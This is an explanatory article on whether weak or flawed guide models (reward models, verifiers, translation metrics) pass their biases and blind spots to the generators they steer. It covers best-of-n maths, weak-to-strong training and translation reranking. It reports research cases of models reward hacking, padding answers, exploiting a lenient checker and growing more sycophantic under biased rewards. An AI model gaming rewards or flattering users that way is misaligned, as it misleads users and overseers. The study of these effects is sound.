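# Do weak guide models pass their biases and blind spots to the stronger models they steer?

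## What does it mean for a weaker model to guide a stronger one?

In many AI systems, one model produces text, code or an image, and another scores, filters or corrects the result. The first model is the generator, and the model whose scores, gradients, probabilities or labels steer it is the guide. Guides are often smaller than generators, because a guide may have to run many times for each output and because judging an answer tends to be easier than writing one. This raises the question of whether a kind of mistake the guide makes repeatedly also appears in the output of a generator that would not have made it alone.

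In a simple case, a user asks a chatbot for help wording a complaint to a landlord. A large language model writes sixteen replies, a much smaller model scores each one, and the user receives the reply with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-n, here with n equal to sixteen, and the sixteen replies are the candidate pool. The small model is a reward model, trained to predict which outputs people prefer. It writes none of the reply, but if its scores rise with length regardless of content, the user will tend to get one of the longer letters in the pool. The large model will then look wordy even if it also writes good short letters.

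Reward models learn from comparisons. People read two or more replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the model until its scores account for their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(reply a preferred to reply b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Here r is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score is only useful for comparing replies to the same prompt. The formula also doesn't separate the reason people chose a reply from features that happened to accompany it. If people preferred thorough replies, and thorough replies were long, a reply can score higher just for being long.

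OpenAI's InstructGPT models, forerunners of ChatGPT, are an early example of small models guiding much larger ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes reward models with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of its size) steering language models with up to 175 billion. OpenAI kept the reward models small to save computing power and because training larger ones could be unstable. In tests, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people whose judgments they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by new people. The people agreed with one another about as often.

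### Four routes from guide to output

When a guide only chooses among finished outputs, its errors can change which output is returned, but the generator is unchanged and still writes every output. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator write 100 solutions to each school arithmetic problem. A verifier, which is a guide that judges whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct, then estimated the probability that each solution was right, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. The generator and verifier were normally the same size. When they varied the two sizes separately, a large generator with a small verifier did clearly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

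A guide can also act before an answer is complete, by discarding partial answers. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had a large model write several short continuations of a reply, scored the partial texts, kept the best few and repeated this until the reply was complete. A text scored higher the more probable it was under a small model tuned on human preferences, relative to an untuned small model. Guided by pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models alone won only about 10% of the time. If each continuation is long enough to finish the reply, and the search keeps only one text, the method reduces to best-of-n. With shorter continuations, the guide acts many times per answer, and wrongly discarding a partial text rules out every answer that would have developed from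 it.

In other systems, the guide alters the generator's calculations. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a small model can shift those probabilities before the system picks one. Zhou and colleagues describe a family of such methods, called proxy or emulated fine-tuning, that measures how tuning changed a small model's probabilities and applies the same change to the large model's. This requires the models to share a vocabulary. A classifier can similarly guide an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the classifier's gradient shows how to change the image slightly to raise the classifier's score, and the system makes that change. These methods can yield outputs that the generator would almost never produce unaided.

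The last route is training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on correct answers, used them to label new examples, and trained much stronger models on those labels. Labels that a weaker model produces to train a stronger one are weak labels, and the stronger model is the student. Students usually outperformed their supervisors, though nothing in the procedure prevents a student from also learning its supervisor's mistakes. Training can also use rewards instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, the guide scores the generator's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely, which is how InstructGPT used its reward models. With either method, the guide's influence remains after the guide is removed, because training changes the generator's own parameters.

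### Why use a weaker guide?

The most obvious reason to use a weak guide is cost. Best-of-100 requires scoring 100 candidates for every answer, and reinforcement learning requires scores throughout training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B. They say cheap judges remain common partly because the accurate one costs more to run. A small guide can also save retraining, since the pairs in Zhou and colleagues' method can steer many large models, including ones whose internal workings the user can't access.

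Small models can be very good at one job, so size is a poor measure of a guide's quality. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to pick the best of several answers in mathematics and code. In several cases it did better than much larger models, and it remained effective on answers from its own untrained base version, which is the same size. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges used to train the same generator to answer science questions. A specialised judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced a better science-answering model than a general judge with 8 billion parameters did.

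Checking also tends to be easier than doing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then grade their own steps. On all but a few problems, the models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. Each model was its own guide, so the result suggests that checking takes less ability than solving but doesn't show how much weaker a guide could be.

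Burns and colleagues had a longer-term motive. They used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors, reasoning that people will be the weak guides if AI systems come to exceed human ability. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, more than any human could reliably check. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. Small models may make different kinds of mistakes from people, and a future system that has learned a great deal about human behaviour may imitate human errors more easily than today's student models imitate the errors of small models.

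### Random error, bias and blind spots

A guide that is wrong a tenth of the time may do little damage or a great deal, depending on which answers it misjudges. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) produced such errors by flipping the verdicts of an exact arithmetic checker with a fixed probability ε. The checker was a program with the answer key, and the generator was a 1-billion-parameter language model, so the guide was made unreliable on purpose and was in no sense weaker than the model it guided.

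If a checker randomly flips each verdict with probability ε, a right answer scores 1 − ε on average and a wrong one scores ε, so right answers stay ahead on average whenever ε is below one half. Flipping a tenth of the verdicts barely hurt training, with two runs keeping 91% and 106% of the gain from the exact checker. Best-of-32 kept only 57% of its possible gain, because a single wrong answer with a flipped verdict can be selected. Hou then swapped in a checker that tested only the format of the answer. Training with it kept 30% and 16% of the gain, while the share of answers in the right format rose to 97%, which suggests that the systematic error redirected improvement rather than just slowing it as random error had.

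A bias is a systematic preference in the guide's scores for a feature that should not affect them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward intended to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies to the same problem without either word. OpenAI doesn't give the size of whatever produced the reward, so this guide was biased but may not have been weak.

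A blind spot is a kind of error that barely changes the guide's scores. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. One guide was a formula that tested whether the cited reasons were enough to determine the decision. A sufficient list of reasons stays sufficient when irrelevant ones are added, so the formula did not penalize padding. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. The guide's score reached 0.940 while an exact measure of faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

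A bias pushes the generator towards a feature, while a blind spot removes a check on an error. The harm from a blind spot therefore depends on whether the generator tends to make that error or can learn that it is rewarded. Padding was rewarded because a longer list is more likely to include everything needed, and in practice the blind spot acted much like a bias towards long lists.

### Inheritance and its lookalikes

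Inheritance is a change in the generator's outputs caused by a systematic error in the guide. To establish the cause, researchers must compare the guided outputs with those the same generator produces on the same prompts with no guide, or with a guide that lacks the error. If an unwanted feature appears in 30% of replies under the original guide and 12% under a corrected one, the inherited part is 18 percentage points. Removing the guide is simpler than correcting it, but the result is harder to interpret because the guide's useful effects disappear too. Correcting a single error isolates its effect, but researchers must first know what the error is.

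Experimenters often avoid that difficulty by introducing the error themselves. Egashira and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters on arithmetic with an exact checker, then again with one that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy improved but levelled off below what the models reached with the exact checker. When it was "python", accuracy fell to near zero as the models began writing Python-like code with an arbitrary number as its result. Only the checker's error differed between the runs, so the gap in accuracy directly measures inheritance.

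A bias that the generator already had can be mistaken for one inherited from the guide. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) examined how ten reward models scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about love and friendship higher than those built on Meta's Llama did, while the Llama-based ones put relatively more weight on words about freedom and success. The underlying Gemma and Llama models showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any reward training. The inheritance in the title is from a base model to the reward model built on it, before any guiding takes place. If a Gemma-based reward model guided a Gemma generator and the replies dwelt on love, the generator's own bias might explain most of that emphasis.

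Two models can also share an error without one influencing the other, for instance if they learned from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Choosing a guide from another model family may not reduce shared errors much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. With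 one of its two readout methods, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

Suppose that guide and generator both favour the same wrong date for a battle. The generator gives that date even without the guide, so compared with an unguided baseline, the guide appears to have changed nothing. A guide that scores the true date higher might remove the error, provided that the candidate pool contains a correct answer. Compared with that baseline, the faulty guide let through an error that the generator already made. Two studies of the same system could therefore reach opposite conclusions about inheritance if they chose different baselines.

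The claim that a training reward caused ChatGPT's goblin mentions is well supported, but the size of the effect is unknown because OpenAI does not report a twin model trained without that reward. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which counts against a general fashion picked up from the internet. The audit also shows that the reward favoured the words.

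### Weak guides and flawed guides

A guide is weak if it is smaller than its generator or performs worse on the task, and flawed if it has a bias or a blind spot. The two properties often occur together, and Burns and colleagues point out that weak labels carry a bias that comes from the weak model's lack of capability. But neither property implies the other, since a small specialised judge can be an excellent guide and an exact program can have a large blind spot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) groups verifiers into programs that compare an answer with a key, programs that run code or check proofs, and language models that judge a response. Asking whether the guide is less capable than the generator makes much sense only for the language models.

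Much of the experimental evidence concerns guides that are flawed but not weak. Researchers plant an error in an otherwise exact checker so that they know the truth about every output. These experiments show the effects of an error in a guide, but not how often small models have such errors or whether a far more capable generator would respond to them in the same way.

Mahmoud and colleagues come closer to linking weakness with flaws, although "weak" in their paper means weaker than another verifier. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, both graded a generator with only 7 billion parameters, so neither was a small model guiding a larger one. A panel of three leading models unanimously rejected about seven times as many of the answers GPT-4o-mini had credited as of those GPT-OSS-120B had credited, but each kind of mistake made up nearly the same share of both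 verifiers' errors. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was passing an answer that met only one of two required conditions. Two verifiers are a small sample to generalise from.

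## How can an error in a guide's scores reach the output?

When a guide selects or reweights a generator's outputs, an error in its scores changes the result only under three conditions:

1. The candidates differ on the feature in question.
2. The guide's score moves with that feature, or with something correlated with it.
3. Selection pressure is above zero, so the scores affect what comes out.

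Suppose a reward model picks one of sixteen letters to a landlord and favours longer ones. If all the letters are equally long, this preference can't affect the choice. If their lengths vary, even a preference for formal wording will favour long letters when the formal ones tend to be longer. If the system returns the first letter whatever its score, errors in the scores have no effect. These conditions don't cover training on weak labels, where a student model can learn errors without any candidates to choose from.

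Whether the conditions hold depends on both the guide and the generator. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's likely outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. In the second case, reinforcement learning is slow even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. The proof doesn't depend on the size of either model, and the experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters. By the same reasoning, even a strong bias toward length has no effect on a generator whose outputs are all the same length, so auditing the guide alone can't show whether a generator will inherit its bias.

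### The reweighting rule

Reinforcement learning with a reward model usually has two aims: a high average score, and outputs that stay close to what the original generator would write. Let π₀(y) be the original generator's probability of giving output y to some prompt, and π(y) the probability under guidance. Training looks for the π that maximises

average score − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π. The number β sets the selection pressure. A large β means only a small penalty for moving away from the original generator, and as β approaches zero, the new probabilities approach the old ones.

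The best π multiplies each output's original probability by e^(β × score):

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the score, and Z is the average of e^(β r(y)) over the original generator's outputs. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that this is the best choice by first rearranging the rule to give the score:

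r(y) = (1/β) × [log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z]

Substituting this into the objective leaves

(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π‖π*)

Log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

The rule is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as an update of beliefs that starts from the generator's original probabilities and treats the score as evidence. On their account, training is only one way to approximate the reweighted distribution. Another is to leave the generator alone and change how it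 samples, for instance by discarding unacceptable outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the rule directly to a fixed pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, giving each response a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Real training only approximates the rule, because computing power is limited and the model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution.

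### What a bonus does to a feature's share

Now suppose that a feature earns a bonus b. An output with the feature scores its quality plus b, and an output without it scores its quality alone. Length is often such a feature, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes. If the feature is independent of quality, the quality part of the score raises both groups of outputs by the same factor on average and cancels out. What remains is

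new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(βb)

If a feature appears in 30% of the generator's outputs, its odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. When βb is 1, the odds rise to about 1.16, so the feature appears in 54% of outputs. When βb is 3, the odds rise to about 8.6, and the feature appears in 90%. A rarer feature can grow by a larger factor and still be uncommon. For example, a feature that starts at 1% reaches about 3% when βb is 1 and 17% when βb is 3.

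The effect on the output depends only on the product of β and b, so a small bias with a large β does as much as a large bias with a small β. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, but have not yet tested, that distressing work conditions shift human raters' preferences. In their example, if this moved the raters' choice between two equally good responses from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fitted their choices exactly would learn a score gap of about 0.12. With β at 10, that gap would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3. If every response of the favoured kind gained the same 0.12, their share of the output would rise from 30% to 59%.

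Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare the biased reward model with one trained without the error. In this comparison, a uniform bonus multiplies the odds of the feature appearing by e^(βb), even when the feature is correlated with quality. Only a comparison with the unguided generator requires the independence assumption, because even a flawless guide will pick more long letters if they are better.

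Real guides don't hand out uniform bonuses. For any yes-or-no feature with an original share of p, Shapira and colleagues show that the rule changes the share by

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(β r(y)) among outputs with the feature and m₀ the average among outputs without it. All three conditions are visible here. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if all of the outputs have the feature or none do. The difference m₁ − m₀ is zero if scores are distributed alike in the two groups, and also if β is zero, because both averages are then 1. The feature that interested Shapira and colleagues was sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They point out that a generator sure enough of the facts to answer the same way whatever the user believes has p(1 − p) close to zero, which leaves a biased guide almost nothing to amplify.

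Under the formula, stronger pressure can also reverse the effect of a bias, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. For example, suppose half of a generator's outputs agree with the user and always score 1. The other half correct the user, and 95% of those score 0 while 5% score 5. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.25, and at a β of 0.3 its share rises from 50% to 53%. At a β of 1, the corrections that score 5 gain so much weight that the share of agreement falls to about 25%. A guide's average preference therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only when the pressure is weak.

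### Best-of-two

Best-of-n depends on how the guide ranks the candidates, not on how far apart their scores are. The smallest case, with two candidates, needs only school probability. Let p again be the feature's share of the generator's outputs, and let w be how often the guide ranks the candidate with the feature higher when exactly one of the two has it. Both candidates have the feature with probability p², and then the output must have it too. Exactly one has it with probability 2p(1 − p), and the guide picks that one a fraction w of the time. The feature's share of the selected outputs is therefore

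p² + 2p(1 − p)w

With p = 0.3 and w = 0.8, the new share is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.426, or 42.6%. Subtracting the original share, p, gives a change of p(1 − p)(2w − 1), which is 12.6 percentage points here. The change is zero when w is one half, so a guide that neither favors nor penalizes the feature does not change its share.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a generator produces one of two answers with equal probability and the score always favours the same one. Best-of-n then returns the favoured answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. For two candidates that is 75%, which matches the formula's result for p = 0.5 and w = 1. With one candidate, the output is whatever the generator wrote.

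A guide can't select a feature that none of the candidates has. If each candidate has a 30% chance of having the feature, two candidates will both lack it 49% of the time, so even a guide that always chose it would raise its share of outputs only to 51%. Larger pools raise this limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that the chance of best-of-n finding a rare flaw that scores well depends on how often the generator produces that flaw and how many candidates the system draws.

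Shapira and colleagues show that, for any number of candidates n, the change in a feature's share equals n times the covariance between having the feature and Uⁿ⁻¹. The covariance is taken across the generator's own outputs, and U is the fraction of those outputs that score no higher than the one in question. With n = 2 and no tied scores, this reduces to the best-of-two formula. As n grows, Uⁿ⁻¹ becomes tiny for all but the top-ranked outputs, so the change depends increasingly on how common the feature is among the highest-scoring outputs.

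They tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar proportions for all three reward models. They then ran best-of-n with a separate generator of 8 billion parameters, slightly larger than the largest reward model. As the number of candidates increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and fell where they had favoured correction.

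The same procedure pushed the generator in opposite directions on different prompts, which is good evidence that the score gap plays a role. It also means that a reward model may not have one general level of sycophancy for a generator to inherit. The cause of the gap is less certain. The two sets of responses were generated with different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have favoured the encouraging style of the agreeing answers rather than the agreement itself.

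### How a blind spot differs from a bias

The best-of-two formula also covers errors that a guide ought to catch. Suppose 10% of candidates contain a wrong number. If the guide always ranks a candidate with a wrong number below one without, w is 0, and the output contains a wrong number only when both candidates do, which happens 1% of the time. If wrong numbers don't affect the guide's scores and aren't correlated with anything else it rewards, w is one half and the rate stays at 10%. Drawing a hundred candidates wouldn't lower that rate, because the choice among them would still be random with respect to wrong numbers.

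The blind spot makes the error rate 9 percentage points higher than it would be with a guide that catches wrong numbers. Many real blind spots will fall between these two cases. For example, a guide that picks the wrong candidate in 30% of mixed pairs would lower the error rate from 10% to 6.4%. How often a guide appears to pick wrongly depends on where the test's errors come from. In developing its benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble catching naturally occurring factual errors than errors a model had been told to make. A test that relies on planted errors may therefore make a blind spot look smaller than it is.

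A blind spot does more harm when the guide rewards something that tends to accompany the error. Suppose half the candidates are fluent and half are clumsy, and that 15% of the fluent ones and 5% of the clumsy ones contain a wrong number. The overall error rate is still 10%. A guide that rewards only fluency returns a fluent candidate whenever the pair contains one, which is 75% of the time. The error rate becomes 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 5% = 12.5%, worse than with no guide. In pairs with one right and one wrong candidate, this guide picks the wrong one about 64% of the time, even though its scores never respond to the numbers. If the two error rates were swapped, so that fluent candidates were more accurate, the same guide would lower the overall rate to 7.5%.

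Unlike a bias, a blind spot adds errors only through such a correlation. The relevant correlation is among candidates for the same prompt, and it can differ from the correlation across a whole dataset. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) examined existing translations, with no guide involved. Human ratings of accuracy and fluency had a correlation of 0.39 across a large set of machine translations, but they usually moved in opposite directions among translations of the same sentence. For the English sentence "I issued you a refund of the book", the most fluent of three German versions was the least accurate, because it used the verb for "gave" instead of "issued". Someone who checked only the whole dataset might conclude that rewarding fluency was harmless, although it would favour the less accurate translation of many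 sentences.

Tuning a translation system to an accuracy metric at first makes its translations more natural, but too much tuning can make them much less natural. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025), from Google, helps explain this by proving that accuracy and naturalness trade off in translation.

Something similar may have happened in the medical and science training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, where the guide graded each answer against a weighted checklist. Items that rewarded an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight in the checklists they analysed, and items that penalised faults made up only 8.6%. After training, answers satisfied 42.5% of the "contains" items, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the fault items, down from 51.6%. Answers also grew longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Even in the medical run graded by GPT-OSS-120B,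 a far larger model than the generator, judges working without the checklist rated the trained model's answers as less factually correct than the original model's. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational and suggest reweighting the checklist or adding items that target specific faults, which would test whether the imbalance was the cause.

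## Do rerankers pass on their preferences and oversights?

Translation is a good place to look for inherited errors because researchers can count some of them. If a German sentence gives 1970 as the year a musician left a band and the English translation gives 1980, the translation is wrong regardless of style. Many translation systems also rely on reranking, in which the generator writes several translations of a sentence and a guide picks one. The guide is usually a metric, a program first built to grade translation systems.

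Some metrics need only the source sentence and a candidate, and choosing the candidate with the highest score is then ordinary best-of-n. Other metrics compare a candidate with a trusted human translation, called a reference, which doesn't exist for a new sentence. Minimum Bayes risk decoding gets around this by letting the candidates serve as references for one another. The metric compares each candidate with all the others, and the system returns the one with the highest average score:

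average score of yᵢ = (1/n) × Σⱼ u(x, yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x is the source sentence, n is the number of candidates, and u is the score the metric gives candidate yᵢ when candidate yⱼ stands in for the reference.

The procedure works like a vote. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates give the year as 1970 and ten give it as 1980. A metric that is sensitive to years will give each of the ten a lower score in 90 comparisons, so they will almost never win. If the metric barely responds to years, the candidate with the best wording will win, whichever year it gives.

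### Wrong numbers and misspelt names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) demonstrated this early and clearly in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained models to translate between German and English, sampled 100 translations of each sentence in a test set of about 1,000 per direction, and used four metrics to select among them. Two of the metrics, BLEU and chrF++, count matching words or strings of characters. The other two were versions of COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. The musician's wrong year comes from this experiment, in which chrF++ selected a version with 1970 and COMET selected one with 1980.

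A program flagged every number that didn't match the source, and Amrhein and Sennrich checked the flagged cases by hand because different numbers can mean the same thing, as with "3 pm" and "15:00". They also measured how well people's names matched those in a human translation.

| Metric that chose the translation | Genuine number errors | Match on people's names, English to German |
|---|---|---|
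| BLEU | 4.4% | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 53.3 |

Only the guide changed between rows, not the generator, so the extra errors come from the guide. The rate of number errors was 2.8 percentage points higher with the 2020 version of COMET than with BLEU, and 12.2 points higher with the 2021 version. But BLEU also makes errors, and the comparison doesn't include a random draw from the samples, so it can't show whether COMET made wrong numbers more common than they were among the samples or only filtered out fewer of them than BLEU did.

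COMET was not a weak guide in this experiment. It uses XLM-R large, a multilingual network with about 550 million parameters, while the translation models followed a standard design with roughly a tenth as many. COMET also agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did, but a guide that is better overall can still pass on more errors of one particular kind.

To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail of a good translation at a time and recorded how far its score fell. With the 2020 version, changing a number lowered the average score by 0.037, changing a name lowered it by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun in the same ways lowered it by 0.232. The gap was widest in translations into German, where replacing one digit lowered the score by 0.011 and replacing a whole noun lowered it by 0.347. One better-chosen word could therefore easily offset a wrong digit in a candidate's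 score.

This explains why an earlier test had missed the problem. The organisers of a 2021 competition for translation metrics tested whether metrics preferred a correct human translation to one with swapped numbers, and COMET mostly did. When nothing else differs between two translations, even a tiny penalty for the error is enough to rank the correct one higher. In a pool of 100 samples, almost everything else differs too, and those differences outweigh such a small penalty. Whether a guide's oversight reaches the output depends on how large the penalty is relative to the usual spread of scores in the pool.

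How a system uses a metric also matters. COMET was trained to compare translations with human references. When Amrhein and Sennrich used each metric to pick the sample closest to two human translations, rather than to other machine samples, the 2021 version's score for matching numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4 in translations into English and from 77.1 to 86.0 in translations into German. The 2020 version's score hardly changed. Much of the 16.6% error rate therefore came from using the 2021 version to compare samples with each other, which it wasn't trained to do, although it still did worse than chrF++ with human references.

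Amrhein and Sennrich also tried to repair the 2020 version. They took about 61,000 translations from its training data, inserted wrong digits or misspelt names, lowered the human ratings to match, and retrained the metric with these examples added. The strongest version of this retraining raised the number-matching score from 90.3 to 92.7 in one direction and from 89.1 to 90.2 in the other, still below BLEU's 93.9 and 91.4. Adding more altered examples didn't help. They suspect that XLM-R represents different numbers in very similar ways after its original training, which would make it hard to restore the distinction through later training.

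### A preference for masculine forms

The number errors come from a blind spot. Metrics can also have biases, and a preference for one grammatical gender is a convenient example to study. In English, "an academic" can be a man or a woman, but an Italian translator has to choose a masculine or feminine form, or rephrase. When the English doesn't indicate the person's gender, neither form is more correct.

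In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 metrics that score translations without a reference translation, using pairs of professional translations that differed only in the words marking gender. Most of the metrics scored the masculine version higher in most languages, and most also scored gendered translations above gender-neutral ones. Within the CometKiwi family, the preference for masculine forms grew with model size. The score differences were small on average, but a filter that used the largest of these metrics, CometKiwi 23 XXL, to discard Italian translations scoring below 0.8 would keep 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones.

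They then used two of the metrics as guides. TowerInstruct, a translation language model, wrote 50 candidate translations for each ambiguous sentence in six languages, and either CometKiwi 22 or CometKiwi 23 XXL picked one. Zaranis and colleagues searched the output for words found only in the feminine or only in the masculine human translation, and subtracted the masculine matches from the feminine ones. A score of zero would mean both genders appeared equally often. Without a guide, TowerInstruct scored −45.67, so it already wrote masculine forms far more often. With CometKiwi 22 the score was −46.84, slightly further from balance, and with CometKiwi 23 XXL it was −43.47, slightly closer.

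CometKiwi 22, with about 0.6 billion parameters, was the only guide smaller than the generator, TowerInstruct, which has about 7 billion. CometKiwi 23 XXL has about 10.7 billion. The larger guide had the stronger preference for masculine forms when only gender differed, so if guides simply passed on their biases, it should have passed on more bias than CometKiwi 22. The results showed the opposite order, so they don't establish that the weak guide passed on its bias and the strong one did not.

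Zaranis and colleagues recommend CometKiwi 23 XXL partly because it is good at identifying the right gender when the sentence reveals it. On such sentences, it chose the wrong form 7% of the time, with slightly fewer errors for women than for men. CometKiwi 22 chose the wrong form 11% of the time, and did so 1.7 times as often for women as for men. But this skill can't explain the reranking result, because the sentences given to TowerInstruct contained no gender clues.

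The choice of baseline may be a better explanation. The unguided translations came from greedy decoding, in which the generator always picks the most probable next token. If it gives the masculine form a probability of 80%, greedy decoding produces that form every time, while random sampling produces the feminine form about a fifth of the time. The 50 sampled candidates therefore probably contained a larger share of feminine forms than the greedy translations did. If a random pick from those candidates would have scored −40, for example, then both guides pushed the output towards masculine forms, and CometKiwi 23 XXL only seemed to do the opposite because its choices were compared with greedy translations.

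That would explain the apparent improvement but not the gap of 3.37 between the two guides. The case of the wrong numbers is similar. Pairs that differ only in gender show which gender a metric prefers, but candidates in a real pool also differ in other wording that affects their scores. A metric that separates good translations from bad ones more sharply could prefer masculine forms more strongly in matched pairs, yet gender could determine its choice less often in a real pool. The feminine candidates may also have been better worded in ways that raised only one metric's scores. Chance is another possible explanation, because Zaranis and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the reranking figures. A shift of 1.17 on a gap of more than 45 is weak evidence that CometKiwi 22 passed on its bias, though the evidence that it has the bias is much stronger.

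### Gains that only the guide can see

Both guides appeared to improve the masculine and feminine translations, which scored higher on COMET-22, another metric. But COMET-22 is closely related to the CometKiwi metrics, and a metric that shares a guide's errors will score some of them as improvements.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) of Google measured how far rerankers can pass on their preferences. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations per sentence in 14 language pairs. The guides were metrics, models built only to score translations. The researchers used each metric in turn to choose among the candidates, then graded the choices with all the metrics. Google has not published the size of Gemini 1.0 Pro, but it was much more capable than its guides in the sense that it was a general-purpose language model.

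Choosing translations with a metric called MetricX reduced the error that MetricX predicted from 1.58 to 0.66, where zero is perfect. Scores on XCOMET-XXL, a different neural metric, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5. But the chosen translations scored slightly worse than greedy decoding on COMET-22, at 84.9 against 85.2, and their score on chrF, which counts matching strings of characters, fell from 57.2 to 50.3. In general, scores improved most on the metric that guided the choice and less on similar metrics, and they often fell on metrics of a different kind.

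Lower scores on word-matching metrics don't prove much, because a good translation can use unexpected words. So Kovacs and colleagues also asked human raters to mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX for Chinese to English, the raters judged the chosen translations significantly worse, even though they scored significantly better on other neural metrics.

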